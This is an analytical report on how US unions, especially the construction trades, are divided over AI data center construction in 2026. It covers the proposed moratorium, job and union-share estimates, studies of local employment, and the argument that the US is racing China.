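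In the same resolution, the delegates supported "responsible data center growth" and demanded that union members build, operate and maintain data centers, and that owners pay their fair share of energy and water costs. They left each state to decide what is fair on tax breaks, on which public employees and construction workers disagree, but wanted any subsidy to come with labor standards and a way to recover the money if a company broke its promises.

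Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, told Mueller, a Semafor reporter, that delegates had debated data centers on the convention floor and resolved not to pit workers against communities. Asked whether that meant she would not support a moratorium, she answered, "No." State leaders at the convention took the same view, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, said hospitals and universities would need the data centers.

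This compromise is workable as long as the federation concentrates on how employers use AI. A state can require a company to disclose that software helped choose whom to lay off without eliminating any electrician's job. Such rules are also popular with workers. Hsu describes an AFL-CIO survey of 1,200 workers in which 95 percent wanted people rather than AI to decide on hiring, firing and pay.

Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, told Bloomberg Law that the resolution fell short. She wanted all the unions in one room to discuss AI's effects on their industries, instead of reacting to the technology and adding labor provisions. The AFL-CIO has survived similar disputes, including one over climate change that set coal miners and construction workers against other members. Todd Vachon, a labor researcher at Rutgers University, thinks this one is more direct because "the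 actual technology is the threat". Workers who expect software to replace their judgment, as a nurse might, gain little from other union members' jobs building data centers.

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are giving the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) $23 million for an AI training center in New York, according to Truthout (2026). That is about 15 times what OpenAI promised the building trades' TradesFutures. Trevor Griffey, a labor historian and an officer of an AFT local, complained that the union had since focused too much on helping teachers adapt to AI and too little on organizing them.

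The money may make the AFT more cautious, but it isn't the only possible reason. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared with Sanders when he called for the moratorium, then told reporters that she wanted safeguards and was deferring to the AFL-CIO. The American Association of University Professors, an AFT affiliate, endorsed the bill anyway. It objects that administrators keep signing expensive AI contracts even though technology executives admit they have no defined educational uses for the products.

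### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25. It would immediately halt construction until Congress passed national safeguards. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026), the safeguards would have to ensure that AI was safe, that workers shared in the economic gains, and that data centers didn't raise utility prices or damage the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable protections.

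The moratorium would apply to data centers that need 20 megawatts or more, the threshold Maine's legislature chose. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), ending it would also require that communities can reject projects, that data centers get no government subsidies, and that developers use union labor and pay prevailing wages.

The union labor condition goes further than Pennsylvania's GRID standards or New Jersey's wage law, neither of which reserves any work for union members. It hasn't won over the building trades because they would lose new projects immediately but get the guarantee of union work only after Congress passed a broad AI law, which it would have no deadline to do. The offer would be more tempting to a local with plenty of other work.

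According to Truthout, Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, argued that a short burst of union construction jobs wasn't worth "the decimation of many, many long-term jobs". His argument depends on AI eliminating those jobs and on a pause preventing it. Even if he is right, the people who would lose long-term jobs are mostly not the people who build data centers, so a construction union would be giving up its own members' work to protect members of other unions.

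About half a dozen union leaders stood with Sanders at an event in April, but Bloomberg Law found that only the nurses' and flight attendants' leaders explicitly supported a slowdown. It also reported in June that the flight attendants had not formally endorsed the bill, but Truthout named them among the bill's backers in August. They may have endorsed it by then, or Truthout may have treated Nelson's general support as an endorsement.

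Construction unions organized against the bill. In May the IBEW asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban and gave them a prewritten social media post. The House version of the bill followed on June 24 with nine cosponsors. It covers expansions as well as new data centers and would make owners report on energy, water and workers' pay, according to the Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

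Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, then endorsed a national moratorium, which alarmed the pipefitters' union, UA. UA's *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026) said he had "blindsided allies and opponents alike", and the union published a letter from its president, Mark McManus. The bill had little chance of passing in the current Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and will lapse in early January. But construction unions usually count on Democrats, and Pallone's committee would have a large say over any new version.

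### What workers on the sites say

The officers who praise data centers don't work on them every day. In December Labor Notes published interviews with members of nine locals that build data centers around the country. An IBEW steward at an Amazon site on the edge of Silicon Valley described 58-hour weeks in halls so crowded that workers shouted at each other to move ladders, and said he "couldn't wait to get off the job". An apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, said older members had told her that contractors "get away with" a lot because the locals want the work.

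She also said her employers were hiring mostly apprentices and construction wiremen, a lower-paid category of temporary worker, with "almost no journeymen" to train them. Others feared that data centers would raise their own electricity bills or make their unions outcasts in their communities.

Both workers spoke under false names because, according to Labor Notes, union officers don't want members to criticize the projects publicly. This makes their accounts hard to check, but the apprentice's statement that data centers provided 60 percent of her local's work fits other evidence. A Columbus building trades official had told Levy that data centers took up at least 40 percent of members' hours across all the crafts. Electricians do an unusually large share of the work on a data center, so both figures are plausible.

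Some construction workers travel across the country for jobs with such long weeks, because with overtime at time and a half, 58 hours pay as much as 67 at the regular rate. Crowding is predictable when a developer is in a hurry to open.

The complaint about training could hurt the unions more, because construction unions sell their labor to companies based on its skill. Apprentices learn much of their trade by working beside journeymen. If a local fills data center jobs with apprentices who have nobody to learn from, it may produce people who have the credential but can't do a wider range of electrical work when the boom ends. The shortage of journeymen makes the apprentice's account believable, but one person in Columbus can't establish how common the problem is.

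Labor Notes, a magazine and organizing project for union activists, has a clear point of view. It calls NABTU's leaders "bigwigs", and its 2026 conference included a session on how unions could "win huge concessions from corporate developers". Its reporter may have met more dissatisfied members than a random sample would include, but if officers discourage criticism, some unhappy members will have kept quiet. The interviews show similar complaints in locals far apart, but not whether most members share them.

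WIRED found a similar range of opinion among individual electricians. One in the Midwest was willing to take a pay cut to work in a data center, became a manager within months, and now avoids telling dates what he does because several lost interest when they found out. Another, an IBEW member named Ryan, turns down calls for data center jobs and says he would find it "really tough" to accept one even after a long time out of work. Hiring halls give members some freedom to refuse work on principle, but for most people refusing is easier when other jobs are available.

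### Would the data centers get built anyway?

McManus answers critics in the labor movement by saying that data centers are "not stopping because of organized labor". This is less obvious than it sounds, because his union, by its own count, has members on nearly every project. If the pipefitters and the IBEW both refused the work, many projects would at least fall behind schedule.

But such a refusal would be very hard to organize. Members on sites with project labor agreements have promised not to strike. A local that turned down new projects would risk losing them to non-union contractors, for whom Meta is already training beginners. And members would be giving up wages mostly to protect other people from AI. McManus is probably right that his union couldn't stop the data centers this way without sacrifices its members would reject.

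The critics mostly ask unions for a smaller sacrifice, which is to stop campaigning for data centers or demand more for their support. The events of 2026 suggest that political support from unions often isn't decisive. Saline Township gave in because of a lawsuit, and in November voters in dozens of towns adopted restrictions. So McManus has a point about the limits of organized labor's power, but he was wrong to assume that the projects would go ahead regardless, since neighbors stopped some of them. A union that wants the work therefore has reason to give neighbors more attention, because its members' next job may depend on them.

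Don Slaiman, an officer of IBEW Local 26 in the Washington, D.C., area, wrote in the New York Times in August that data centers were the best opportunity for blue-collar workers in generations. If unions "reflexively say no", he argued, the jobs will move to states where unions are weaker. Marzullo, the business manager of an IBEW local in New York, likewise urged a legislator to oppose a moratorium there, warning that it would send "good-paying union jobs to other states".

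Slaiman's warning is most convincing when one state acts alone. A developer needs fiber-optic connections and cheap land and power, but it often has several possible sites and can skip New York for a year. The warning became weaker as restrictions spread. Texas, where construction unions have little political influence, halted approvals three weeks after New York did, and in December Labor Notes counted 14 more states that were considering a pause. A project that moves may still use union labor, as Project Blue in Arizona is supposed to, but such agreements are rare in states where these unions have little influence.

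The argument that a ban would push projects to other states doesn't apply to the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, which would impose a national moratorium, but the IBEW opposes that bill just as firmly. Its members would lose the new work whether the projects moved to Texas or were never built, so competition between states can't be the union's main objection to a ban.

### How much leverage does the opposition give unions?

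Stephen Lerner, a union organizer for 50 years who worked on the Justice for Janitors campaign, thinks the building trades are on the wrong side. In Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he argues that unions grow when they belong to a broader movement and that the revolt against data centers is one of the biggest in recent history.

Lerner also thinks the construction boom could weaken the unions. At the end of World War II, about 80 percent of US construction workers belonged to unions, most of them working under area-wide agreements. Now 11 percent do. Membership has stayed near one million while the industry has added almost seven million jobs. Lerner says unions came to rely on project labor agreements for the best-paid big jobs and let ordinary construction go non-union. He says this happened in Washington in the 1970s and 1980s, when building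 the Metro absorbed the union workforce, and he expects data centers to have the same effect.

The figures are alarming for the unions, but they don't show that large projects caused the decline. Non-union contractors might have taken over the smaller jobs anyway by charging less. A boom can also help a local recruit members, as the sheet metal workers hope to do in Tucson, and NABTU reported record membership in 2025. The risk Lerner describes is greatest where a local sends nearly all its members to data centers and has nobody left for schools and offices. A contractor who can't get union workers for two years will find others and may not come back.

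Better evidence supports the more limited claim that opposition makes developers offer more. In *Builders must be part of the response to data center opposition* (Kambhammettu, 2026), an Amazon Web Services construction manager acknowledged in June that opposition was adding to costs and the risk of delay. Labor Notes observes that developers who once demanded tax breaks now make expensive concessions. In Maryland last summer, one developer offered a record $110 million for schools and amenities near a proposed 2,100-acre data center, almost eight times what Saline Township got.

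But local politicians put the Maryland project on hold under pressure from activists. A union that had relied on the opposition to improve its terms would have had no project to work on. Unions face the same risk wherever opponents want to stop a data center rather than improve it, and many do. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) cites surveys in which opposition to local data centers rose from 49 percent in March to 61 percent in July. In a separate August poll, more than six in ten Americans were strongly opposed.

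Jacobin, a socialist magazine, nevertheless argues that the public mood puts construction unions in a good position to make demands about safety, job protection and a share of the profits. Its earlier article, *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), described a moratorium as the only leverage available for winning democratic control of AI, not as the goal itself. This strategy requires people who would accept a data center on good terms. The building trades could provide some of them, but only if they were willing to oppose projects with bad terms.

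They seldom do this in public. The Carpenters came closest, in their dispute with the developer in Vineland, New Jersey. That campaign led to the state's wage law, which suggests that a union can gain from a public fight with a developer without joining the campaign for a moratorium. But so far, most concessions developers have made to local opponents have been money and limits on noise or water use. Unless a union takes part in those negotiations, stronger opposition may improve the neighbors' terms without improving the labor terms.

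### Compromises with community groups

Labor Notes reports that a few top building trades officers have begun to compromise with community groups because so many projects face obstacles. That would be a considerable change from May, when the IBEW described data centers as "flashpoints for misinformation", and July, when the pipefitters urged members to "set the record straight" with opponents.

The two sides already agree on a good deal. The AFL-CIO's resolution and the one submitted to AFSCME both call for more disclosure from developers, labor standards on the projects and a voice for the communities around them. At a National League of Cities meeting, speakers recommended community benefit agreements and binding operating agreements as ways for cities to get more from developers (Lawrence (2026), in *Cities have leverage over data center developers, experts say*). The Federation of American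 Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyzes eight signed community benefits agreements to help other communities negotiate. A union and a neighborhood group could ask for hiring terms and noise limits in the same agreement.

Tax breaks would be harder to settle. Virginia's building trades fought to keep an exemption worth well over a billion dollars a year, while AFSCME's members work for the governments that give up the revenue. A moratorium is harder still, because a community group that accepts a data center in return for better terms can no longer keep it out. A construction union that accepts a pause also has to explain it to members waiting for work.

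## How many jobs data centers bring, and to whom

Construction unions defend data centers mainly as a source of work. In a few regions, data centers now provide about half of some locals' hours, but nationally they make up only about 5 percent of construction spending. Most of the jobs end when the building opens.

### Data centers' share of construction

Builders were spending on data centers at a rate of $105.2 billion a year in October 2026, 93.9 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026). Spending had risen for 11 months in a row. The Census Bureau counts data centers as private office buildings, and they now account for more than two-thirds of that category, up from 11 percent before the pandemic.

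But offices are a small part of what the country builds. Spending on all construction in October ran at an annual rate of $2,215.7 billion, according to *Total Construction Spending* (2026), a FRED data page from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Data centers therefore made up about 4.7 percent of the total.

Plautz gave a much higher figure in June, writing that data centers had reached nearly 30 percent of the value of all construction in March. He credited the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the U.S. Census Bureau publishes the spending figures. Thirty percent would be about $650 billion a year, more than six times the October rate, and spending was lower in the spring than in October. EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026) puts the increase since the start of the year at $49.7 billion, which implies a rate of about $55.5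 billion in January, or roughly 2.5 percent of all construction.

All private office building, including data centers, made up less than 7 percent of construction in September, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026). The 30 percent figure therefore can't be a share of all construction, though it may be a share of something narrower, such as newly started commercial projects.

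The official figures exclude racks and servers, according to Building Design+Construction's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* (2026), so they aren't comparable with the investment totals that companies announce. The Census Bureau also counts power plants separately. Power construction was running at $191.7 billion a year in September, 11.1 percent more than a year earlier, and data centers' demand for electricity probably explains part of that increase.

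Data centers are a small part of the construction industry, but Labor Notes' *Unions Held the Line in 2025 Membership Numbers* attributes 70 percent of construction growth in 2025 to them. Most other building did worse in 2026. By September, total construction spending was 2.7 percent lower than a year earlier, with residential building down 8.8 percent and factory building down 17 percent.

Contractors' backlogs, the work they have agreed to do but haven't finished, show the same split. Obando (2026), in *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October*, reported that backlogs fell. Anirban Basu, chief economist of the contractors' association ABC, blamed the drop largely on worsening prospects for the 88 percent of contractors with no data center work. A union local looking for its members' next job therefore has fewer alternatives to data centers than a year ago.

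### How much of the work is union

Estimates of the union share range from 11 percent to more than 90 percent, and all of them can be right because they measure different things.

The lowest figure is for the whole industry. Union members made up 11.1 percent of the 9 million people employed in construction in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). About 8 million workers were therefore not members. ABC's release put that number at 9 million, which is the bureau's total with union members included. The total also includes construction companies' office staff. Among people in construction and extraction occupations, whoever employs them, 16.4 percent were union members.

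The Associated General Contractors estimates that union workers do roughly a third of the labor on data centers. Levy reports that the association inferred this from a survey and the union share of commercial building. Commercial building excludes houses, which probably explains much of the gap between a third and 11 percent.

The pipefitters' figure of more than 90 percent is the share of data center projects that have any union members on them. Mark McManus called this "a market share", but that would be the share of all data center pipefitting that his members do, which could be much lower.

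Suppose contractors are building ten data centers with 1,000 workers each. Three sites are entirely union. On six others, the only union members are 50 pipefitters per site, and the last site has none. The pipefitters' union then has members on 90 percent of the projects, but 33 percent of the workers, or 3,300 of 10,000, belong to a union. Data centers are such a small part of construction that the union membership rate among all US construction workers can stay near 11 percent.

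These figures also suggest that data centers matter more to the unions than to the industry as a whole. If union members do a third of the work on data centers and 11 percent of all construction work, then data centers, with 4.7 percent of construction spending, would provide about 14 percent of union work. That estimate is probably too high, because data centers contain so much expensive electrical equipment that labor is likely a smaller part of their cost than in other construction. Labor Notes can still reasonably call data centers "a small share of union construction nationally", but the share is probably larger than 4.7 percent.

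The national estimate of a third is a poor guide to any single project. In 24 states, at least 90 percent of construction workers did not belong to a union in 2025, according to Associated Builders and Contractors. These state figures are rough because the federal survey reaches few union members in each state.

Pay depends considerably on whether a site is union. Full-time union members in construction had median earnings of $1,585 a week in 2025, 40 percent more than the $1,132 for non-members. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that some of the gap reflects differences in occupation and region. For example, an electrician in Washington would earn more than a laborer in rural Texas even if neither belonged to a union.

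### The locals that depend on data centers

Some locals rely on data centers far more than the national figures suggest. Don Slaiman told Levy that data centers accounted for at least half the hours worked by members of IBEW Local 26, in the Washington area. The estimate for all crafts in central Ohio is about 40 percent. Both figures come from people inside the unions.

Levy found unions in several states doubling their apprentice classes and expanding their training centers. NABTU's membership and apprentice numbers hit records in 2025, and Sean McGarvey compared the growth to that of the 1950s. He credited data centers, but also power plants and laws from Joe Biden's presidency that subsidized semiconductor and battery factories, energy efficiency projects and transmission lines.

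Federal figures also show that the number of union members in construction rose by about 79,000, or 8.6 percent, between 2024 and 2025. The comparison isn't exact, because a government shutdown prevented data collection for October 2025. According to Labor Notes, the union share of construction workers was still lower than in 2023 or a decade ago. That share can fall even when union membership is at a record, if the industry's workforce grows faster.

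Factory construction, another of the causes McGarvey named, has since weakened. Spending on factories fell by $34.8 billion a year between September 2025 and September 2026. Spending on data centers rose by about $51 billion in the year to October, so they may have employed many of the people who had been building factories. That was good for those workers, but it has left the unions more dependent on a single industry than they were when their membership began to grow.

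### Investment per job in Saline and Jay

Supporters of a data center usually cite its cost and how many jobs it would bring. The table compares the disputed projects in Saline Township, Michigan, and Jay, Maine, with Meta's data center in Sarpy County, Nebraska, which is already operating. The job numbers come from Michigan Public, the Maine Governor's Office and *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, by the economists Bahar and Wright.

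| Project | Investment | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Investment per construction job | Investment per permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline (under construction) | $16 billion | 2,500 | 450 | $6.4 million | $36 million |
| Jay (proposed) | $550 million | 800 | 100 | $0.7 million | $5.5 million |
| Sarpy County (operating) | $2.5 billion | 1,300 at peak | 300 | $1.9 million | $8.3 million |

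By these ratios, Jay would get nine times as many construction jobs per dollar as Saline, but that doesn't mean Jay had the better offer. The totals may not cover the same things, since one company may include the computing equipment and another only the building. Saline's ratio has also changed without any cut in jobs, and is about $96 million per permanent job at the $43 billion valuation of July 2026.

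The job numbers are just as hard to compare. A promise of 2,500 construction jobs may mean that 2,500 people will work on the site at its busiest, or that 2,500 people will work there at some point, perhaps for only a few months each. Counting in job-years, each equal to one person's full-time work for a year, avoids this problem. A crew of 2,500 that stays for two years does 5,000 job-years of work, while 2,500 people who each stay for six months do only 1,250.

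Hours worked are a better guide than headline job numbers, and some are available for Saline. Oracle had counted 300,000 hours of union labor there by June 1, after roughly seven months of construction. At 2,000 hours per person per year, that is about 150 job-years. The final total should be far higher because most of the hiring was still to come. But a project can be months into construction and have provided much less work than its headline number of jobs suggests.

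Counting in job-years also makes the permanent jobs look more important. Saline's 450 permanent workers would do 5,400 job-years of work over the 12 years of the project's local tax break, slightly more than a construction crew of 2,500 would do in two years. But the permanent workers won't be the same people as the construction crew, and few of them are likely to belong to the building trades.

These figures don't measure what a town gains, because the investment isn't the town's money and much of it goes to companies elsewhere that make chips and electrical equipment. A more useful figure for local officials is how much tax they give up for each job. At the July valuation, Saline's tax break comes to about $327,000 a year for each permanent job. That would be far too much to pay for jobs alone, but the project's value to local governments depends much more on the tax it will still pay.

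One hundred permanent jobs would matter more in Jay than in a county that includes Ann Arbor, where they would make little difference. The closure of Jay's paper mill cost the area hundreds of well-paid jobs, according to the Maine Governor's Office, so the new positions would replace a noticeable part of that loss.

A data center job may draw a worker from another project rather than add to total employment. Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026), in *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*, reported that the projects were raising wages for skilled trades but also worsening labor shortages and raising costs for homes and other businesses. An electrician who leaves a hospital project for a data center gets better pay, but the hospital has to find a replacement. The job is a clear gain for someone who was on an out-of-work list, but fewer of the jobs go to such workers in a region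 where nearly every electrician is already employed.

### What studies of local employment found

Until recently there was little independent evidence on whether data centers increase local employment. Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, noted that earlier work was mostly descriptive or relied on input-output models. These models apply fixed ratios to a project's planned spending to estimate how many jobs it will support at businesses such as suppliers and restaurants. They generally assume the project doesn't take workers away from other employers. The figure of 1,500 countywide jobs that the companies promised around Saline may well come from such a model.

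Several 2026 studies instead looked at what happened in counties that got data centers. In the Athens Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, researchers compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. In the first three years after an opening, employment rose by about 0.9 percent on average, wages by 1.1 percent and the number of business establishments by 1 percent. Over a longer period, the gains were about 3.5 percent, 5 percent and 4.7 percent.

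In a county with 50,000 jobs, 0.9 percent would be 450 jobs and 3.5 percent would be 1,750. Gains varied widely around the average, with better-off cities gaining more than rural areas. The study is probably the one by Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech that Benzinga summarized, which found that metropolitan counties got most of the gains while many rural communities saw only limited improvement. One likely reason is that a city already has contractors, suppliers and technology companies that can benefit from a data center, while a farming township has to bring most of them in. Anyone who uses the average to promote a project on farmland is therefore likely to overstate its benefits.

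This kind of comparison can overstate the effect of data centers, because companies choose places with good power supplies, fiber-optic connections and prospects for growth. A county that attracts a data center might have grown faster than others anyway. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by using two older facts about each county to predict where data centers would grow: how close the county was to a long-distance fiber node, and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They multiplied each by the growth of data centers abroad, so that the prediction wouldn't depend on recent decisions by the county or by companies building there. Then they tested whether counties with more predicted growth did better between 1995 and 2020.

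These counties gained jobs, businesses and income. Construction employment rose most over the shorter periods, as expected if much of the work ends when the buildings are finished, while gains in data processing jobs lasted longer. House and electricity prices rose too. In the version published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Alvarez and colleagues add that the effect on electricity prices emerged later and that public water use increased.

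The method only partly solves the problem. Growth abroad in a given period is the same number for every US county, so the predictions differ between counties only because of fiber and education. A county with good fiber connections and many college students in 1980 probably had other advantages in the internet economy after 1995. The study's estimate of data centers' effect may therefore include some growth that software companies or universities brought.

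The study's construction result is also an incomplete test of the unions' argument. The industry codes it uses cover general building contractors but not electrical and plumbing contractors, so the result leaves out many of the workers who benefit most from data centers. The income results help a little with the separate problem that workers may live outside the county, because they come from tax returns and reported wages also rose.

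A third group of results has already changed. The May 5 draft of *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright 2026) used synthetic controls to study about 770 data centers. This method compares employment in each county that gets a data center with employment in a weighted mix of counties without one, chosen so that the mix's past employment followed a similar path. The draft found that total private employment rose by 4 to 5 percent and information-sector employment by 22 percent. But Brookings' summary of the research, *New evidence on data center employment effects*, later carried a note that a larger sample had led to revised findings on employment, wages and home prices. The May figures are no longer a good basis for a forecast.

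The evidence suggests that data centers bring some lasting employment, mostly to places that were already doing well. But Alvarez and colleagues' data end in 2020, before anyone was building gigawatt AI campuses. A campus like Saline's needs far more construction labor than an older data center and may draw workers from several states, so past results could understate the amount of construction work while overstating how much local residents benefit. The studies also don't separate union jobs from non-union ones.

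### What a slowdown would do

Basu expects projects already approved to keep spending high for "the next few quarters", according to Peck. After that, Peck sees risks from the backlash in the midterm elections and from trouble in AI stocks.

If data center spending fell by almost half, it would only return to its level of January 2026. The construction industry would lose about 2 percent of its work. But if data center work around Washington fell by the same proportion, Local 26 would lose nearly a quarter of its hours, which is close to the share of the IBEW's construction members who were out of work in the 2008 recession.

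Union locals managed with that amount of data center work in January, but it would be harder now because they have been admitting more apprentices and there are fewer factories and houses to build. Power construction is one of the few large categories still growing, and it would employ some electricians, pipefitters and boilermakers. But some of that growth depends on data centers, so a fall in AI investment could reduce both kinds of work at once.

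The effect of a slowdown on union members would also depend on its cause. If one state stops approving data centers, members can travel to another that still approves them. If technology companies cut their spending, the jobs disappear everywhere, and travelers go home to locals that have no work for them either. Where travelers come last on the hiring list, they would be the first to go without work, which would protect a busy local's own members for a while but shift part of the unemployment to the travelers' home areas.

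Apprentices would be in a worse position than journeymen because they need paid work to complete their training. If the work runs out in 2028, an electrician who started in 2026 will have trained for two years without earning the credential, and may be behind journeymen in line for the remaining jobs. Labor Notes suggested in its article on 2025 membership that new members might leave the unions if the unionized jobs didn't continue. In one such slump, Boilermakers Local 154 took no apprentices for four years.

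If data center construction slows, retirements should offset some of the lost work, since retiring electricians will need to be replaced. A well-trained apprentice could move to work on hospitals, schools or transmission lines, though one who had worked almost entirely on data centers might find that harder.

A local can reduce the risk by taking fewer apprentices and filling its current jobs with travelers. But travelers are scarce when every region is busy, and a local that can't fill its jobs may lose them to non-union firms.

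## The argument that America is in a race with China

A data center's construction jobs mostly benefit the workers and their communities. The allies' other main argument is that the whole country needs the project because the United States has to stay ahead of China in AI. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, made this argument at a hearing on data center permits. He said that if the country fails to build the infrastructure, it will "fall behind China in AI research" and also in economic growth, science and good jobs.

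Used against a local restriction, the argument has four steps:

1. The country that leads in AI will have more economic and military power.
2. To lead, the United States needs a great deal of computing capacity on its own soil.
3. Anything that delays American data centers therefore helps China.
4. So a town or state that blocks or restricts data centers harms national security.

The first three steps are about countries, but a town council has to decide about one building.

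### Companies and federal officials made it first

The industry was linking data centers to national security a year before the union statements of 2026. In April 2025, Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, told a House subcommittee that AI, data centers and their power use were "critical to the future of America's economy and national security" (*Written Testimony of Josh Levi*, 2025). On July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended an aggressive buildout of data centers and changes to environmental reviews to speed them up, according to Morgan Lewis' *‘America’s AI Action Plan’ Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025). An executive order of the same date, which the AI Now Institute cites, dealt with speeding up federal permits.

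Investors also made this argument. *CEOs, lawmakers look to tackle infrastructure 'bottlenecks'* (Witkowski, 2026) reported BlackRock's warning that the boom's demands for capital and labor could undermine the US position in the AI race. Semafor's *BlackRock CEO Fink predicts AI 'bankruptcies'* (2026) reported that chief executive Larry Fink said he worried more about the country "losing to China" than about companies overspending. He was speaking at BlackRock's summit in March, where Altman and McGarvey announced their partnership. BlackRock raises money for data centers, so it has an interest in people taking that view.

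By the time Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their federal moratorium later that month, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had already warned that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Burgum and wrote, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China."

### What union officers say about China

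Levy reported in May that unions were echoing this argument, but he quoted no union officer making it. Some officers may have made it at meetings or in interviews he didn't quote. In print, union officers talk far more about work and seldom mention China.

The clearest exception is a guide of talking points that the pipefitters' union, the United Association (2026), published for its locals in July. The union writes that the energy grid, national security and communications depend on secure data centers, and asks readers to imagine what would happen if these "were built in China instead of the United States". That is the only mention of China in 12 pages, most of which deal with jobs, training and winning over local officials. A few lines earlier, the union warns that it and the country could both get left behind, then adds, "Worse, we are going to leave jobs on the table." The word "worse"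 may just be careless, but treating lost jobs as the greater harm fits the rest of the guide.

In December, Hutsell (2026), a Boilermakers representative, came close to the full argument in *The time is now to embrace data centers*. He wants the technology to stay in the United States and calls it "vital for our national security", but doesn't say which country might get it otherwise. He starts with the "millions of man-hours" that data centers and their power plants provide, and what those hours add to members' pensions. Brent Booker, the Laborers' president, called data center growth "vital to our nation's competitive edge" in a union statement (LIUNA, 2026).

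The electricians' union, the IBEW, is vaguer still. At a workshop that the union described in May, its strategist Nettie Stuckey said that the United States should be a leader in AI and that "data centers should be built by union labor". In *Seizing the Moment*, the union's president, Cooper (2026), wrote about the "economic edge" of the United States and Canada together. The IBEW has members in both countries, and the Canadians have little to gain from an argument about American soil.

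Some union bodies do not mention foreign rivals. The Cleveland Building and Construction Trades Council's *Statement of Principles on Data Centers* (2026) presents data centers as essential to "our region's economic competitiveness". The council warns that communities blocking them will lose revenue, jobs and influence, presumably to other parts of the United States.

In the joint announcements, company leaders make most of the geopolitical arguments. When NABTU announced the Michigan labor agreement, Altman spoke of "democratic AI" and Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, of "American AI leadership". McGarvey called the agreement an important step for "America's AI future", then turned to safety, training and craftsmanship. In Meta's August announcement, the company's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said tradespeople were helping America's values "lead the AI race globally". McGarvey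 focused on who gets hired, saying he wanted the country's future built by "the men and women of America".

These eight union statements, counting McGarvey's two separately, all argue from jobs or training. Two mention national security, and one names China. They aren't a random sample, and union officers may speak less cautiously at crowded council meetings. But if unions are echoing the companies, they mostly do it by saying that America should lead and leaving the audience to infer that the rival is China.

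### Would a slower buildout help China?

Some evidence suggests that data centers matter to the military. The Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's data centers near Memphis, arguing that shutting them down would put military operations at risk, according to Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk*. Government lawyers had a reason to put the risk strongly, but at least they were talking about a particular site. Their argument doesn't show that the next data center is equally important. The United Association's examples of why people need data centers include everyday uses such as Netflix, Uber and smart TVs.

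The United States has far more data centers than China. *Trusted Union Contractors Offer Skilled Workforce for Responsible Data Center Construction*, a release promoting union carpentry contractors that the Journal of Cyber Policy carried, cites a count of 5,388 American data centers, more than ten times China's number. The count is a poor measure of computing power because it treats a gigawatt campus the same as a small server building. But the United States is also well ahead in AI computing power, partly because US export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

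Even so, the best Chinese models are generally only months behind the best American ones. Supporters of the race argument can reasonably say that such a short lead leaves no room for delay. But if Chinese developers can stay this close with much less computing, more data centers may not give the United States as long a lead as supporters assume. More computing would still help American companies serve more customers and run more experiments.

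A pause would also take time to have an effect. New York's order and the first one in Texas stopped new approvals but did not shut down data centers already running. Even the first part of the Saline campus should take more than a year to build. If other projects take about as long, a one-year halt to approvals now would mainly reduce the computing available in 2028 and after.

The pipefitters' question about China also leaves out several more likely outcomes. A developer that can't build in Maine will look at other states first, then perhaps at Canada or another ally. Export controls would make it hard to put the same chips in China. Federal officials also don't seem to think every useful data center has to be on US soil. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists designing an "AI Export Package" among the tasks in carrying out the White House plan.

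### One state's pause, or forty percent of the country

A pause in a single state usually affects a small share of the data center projects planned nationwide. The projects that New York halted were worth about $10 billion. The pipefitters valued large data center projects nationwide at more than $1.9 trillion as of August 2025, which would make New York's share about 0.5 percent. The Jay project in Maine is about 0.03 percent. Developers will never build many of the projects in the national total, but if they build only a quarter of them, New York's share would still be about 2 percent.

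Some of the halted work will also move. In October, Bousquin (2026) reported in *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* that the largest technology companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects despite state restrictions. The unions expect projects to move too, as they argued in Colorado and Illinois. In its guide, the United Association warns communities that if they refuse a data center, "someone else will get that opportunity instead of you". If so, the country loses very little when one community refuses a project.

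The same guide contains a better argument for national concern, although the union uses it to reassure people who fear that one data center will lead to many. The guide says that only a few "unicorn sites" have the necessary power, fiber, zoning and terrain. If good sites are that rare, each refusal reduces what the country can build. But then the union can't also claim that a project refused at one of these sites will simply go to the next town.

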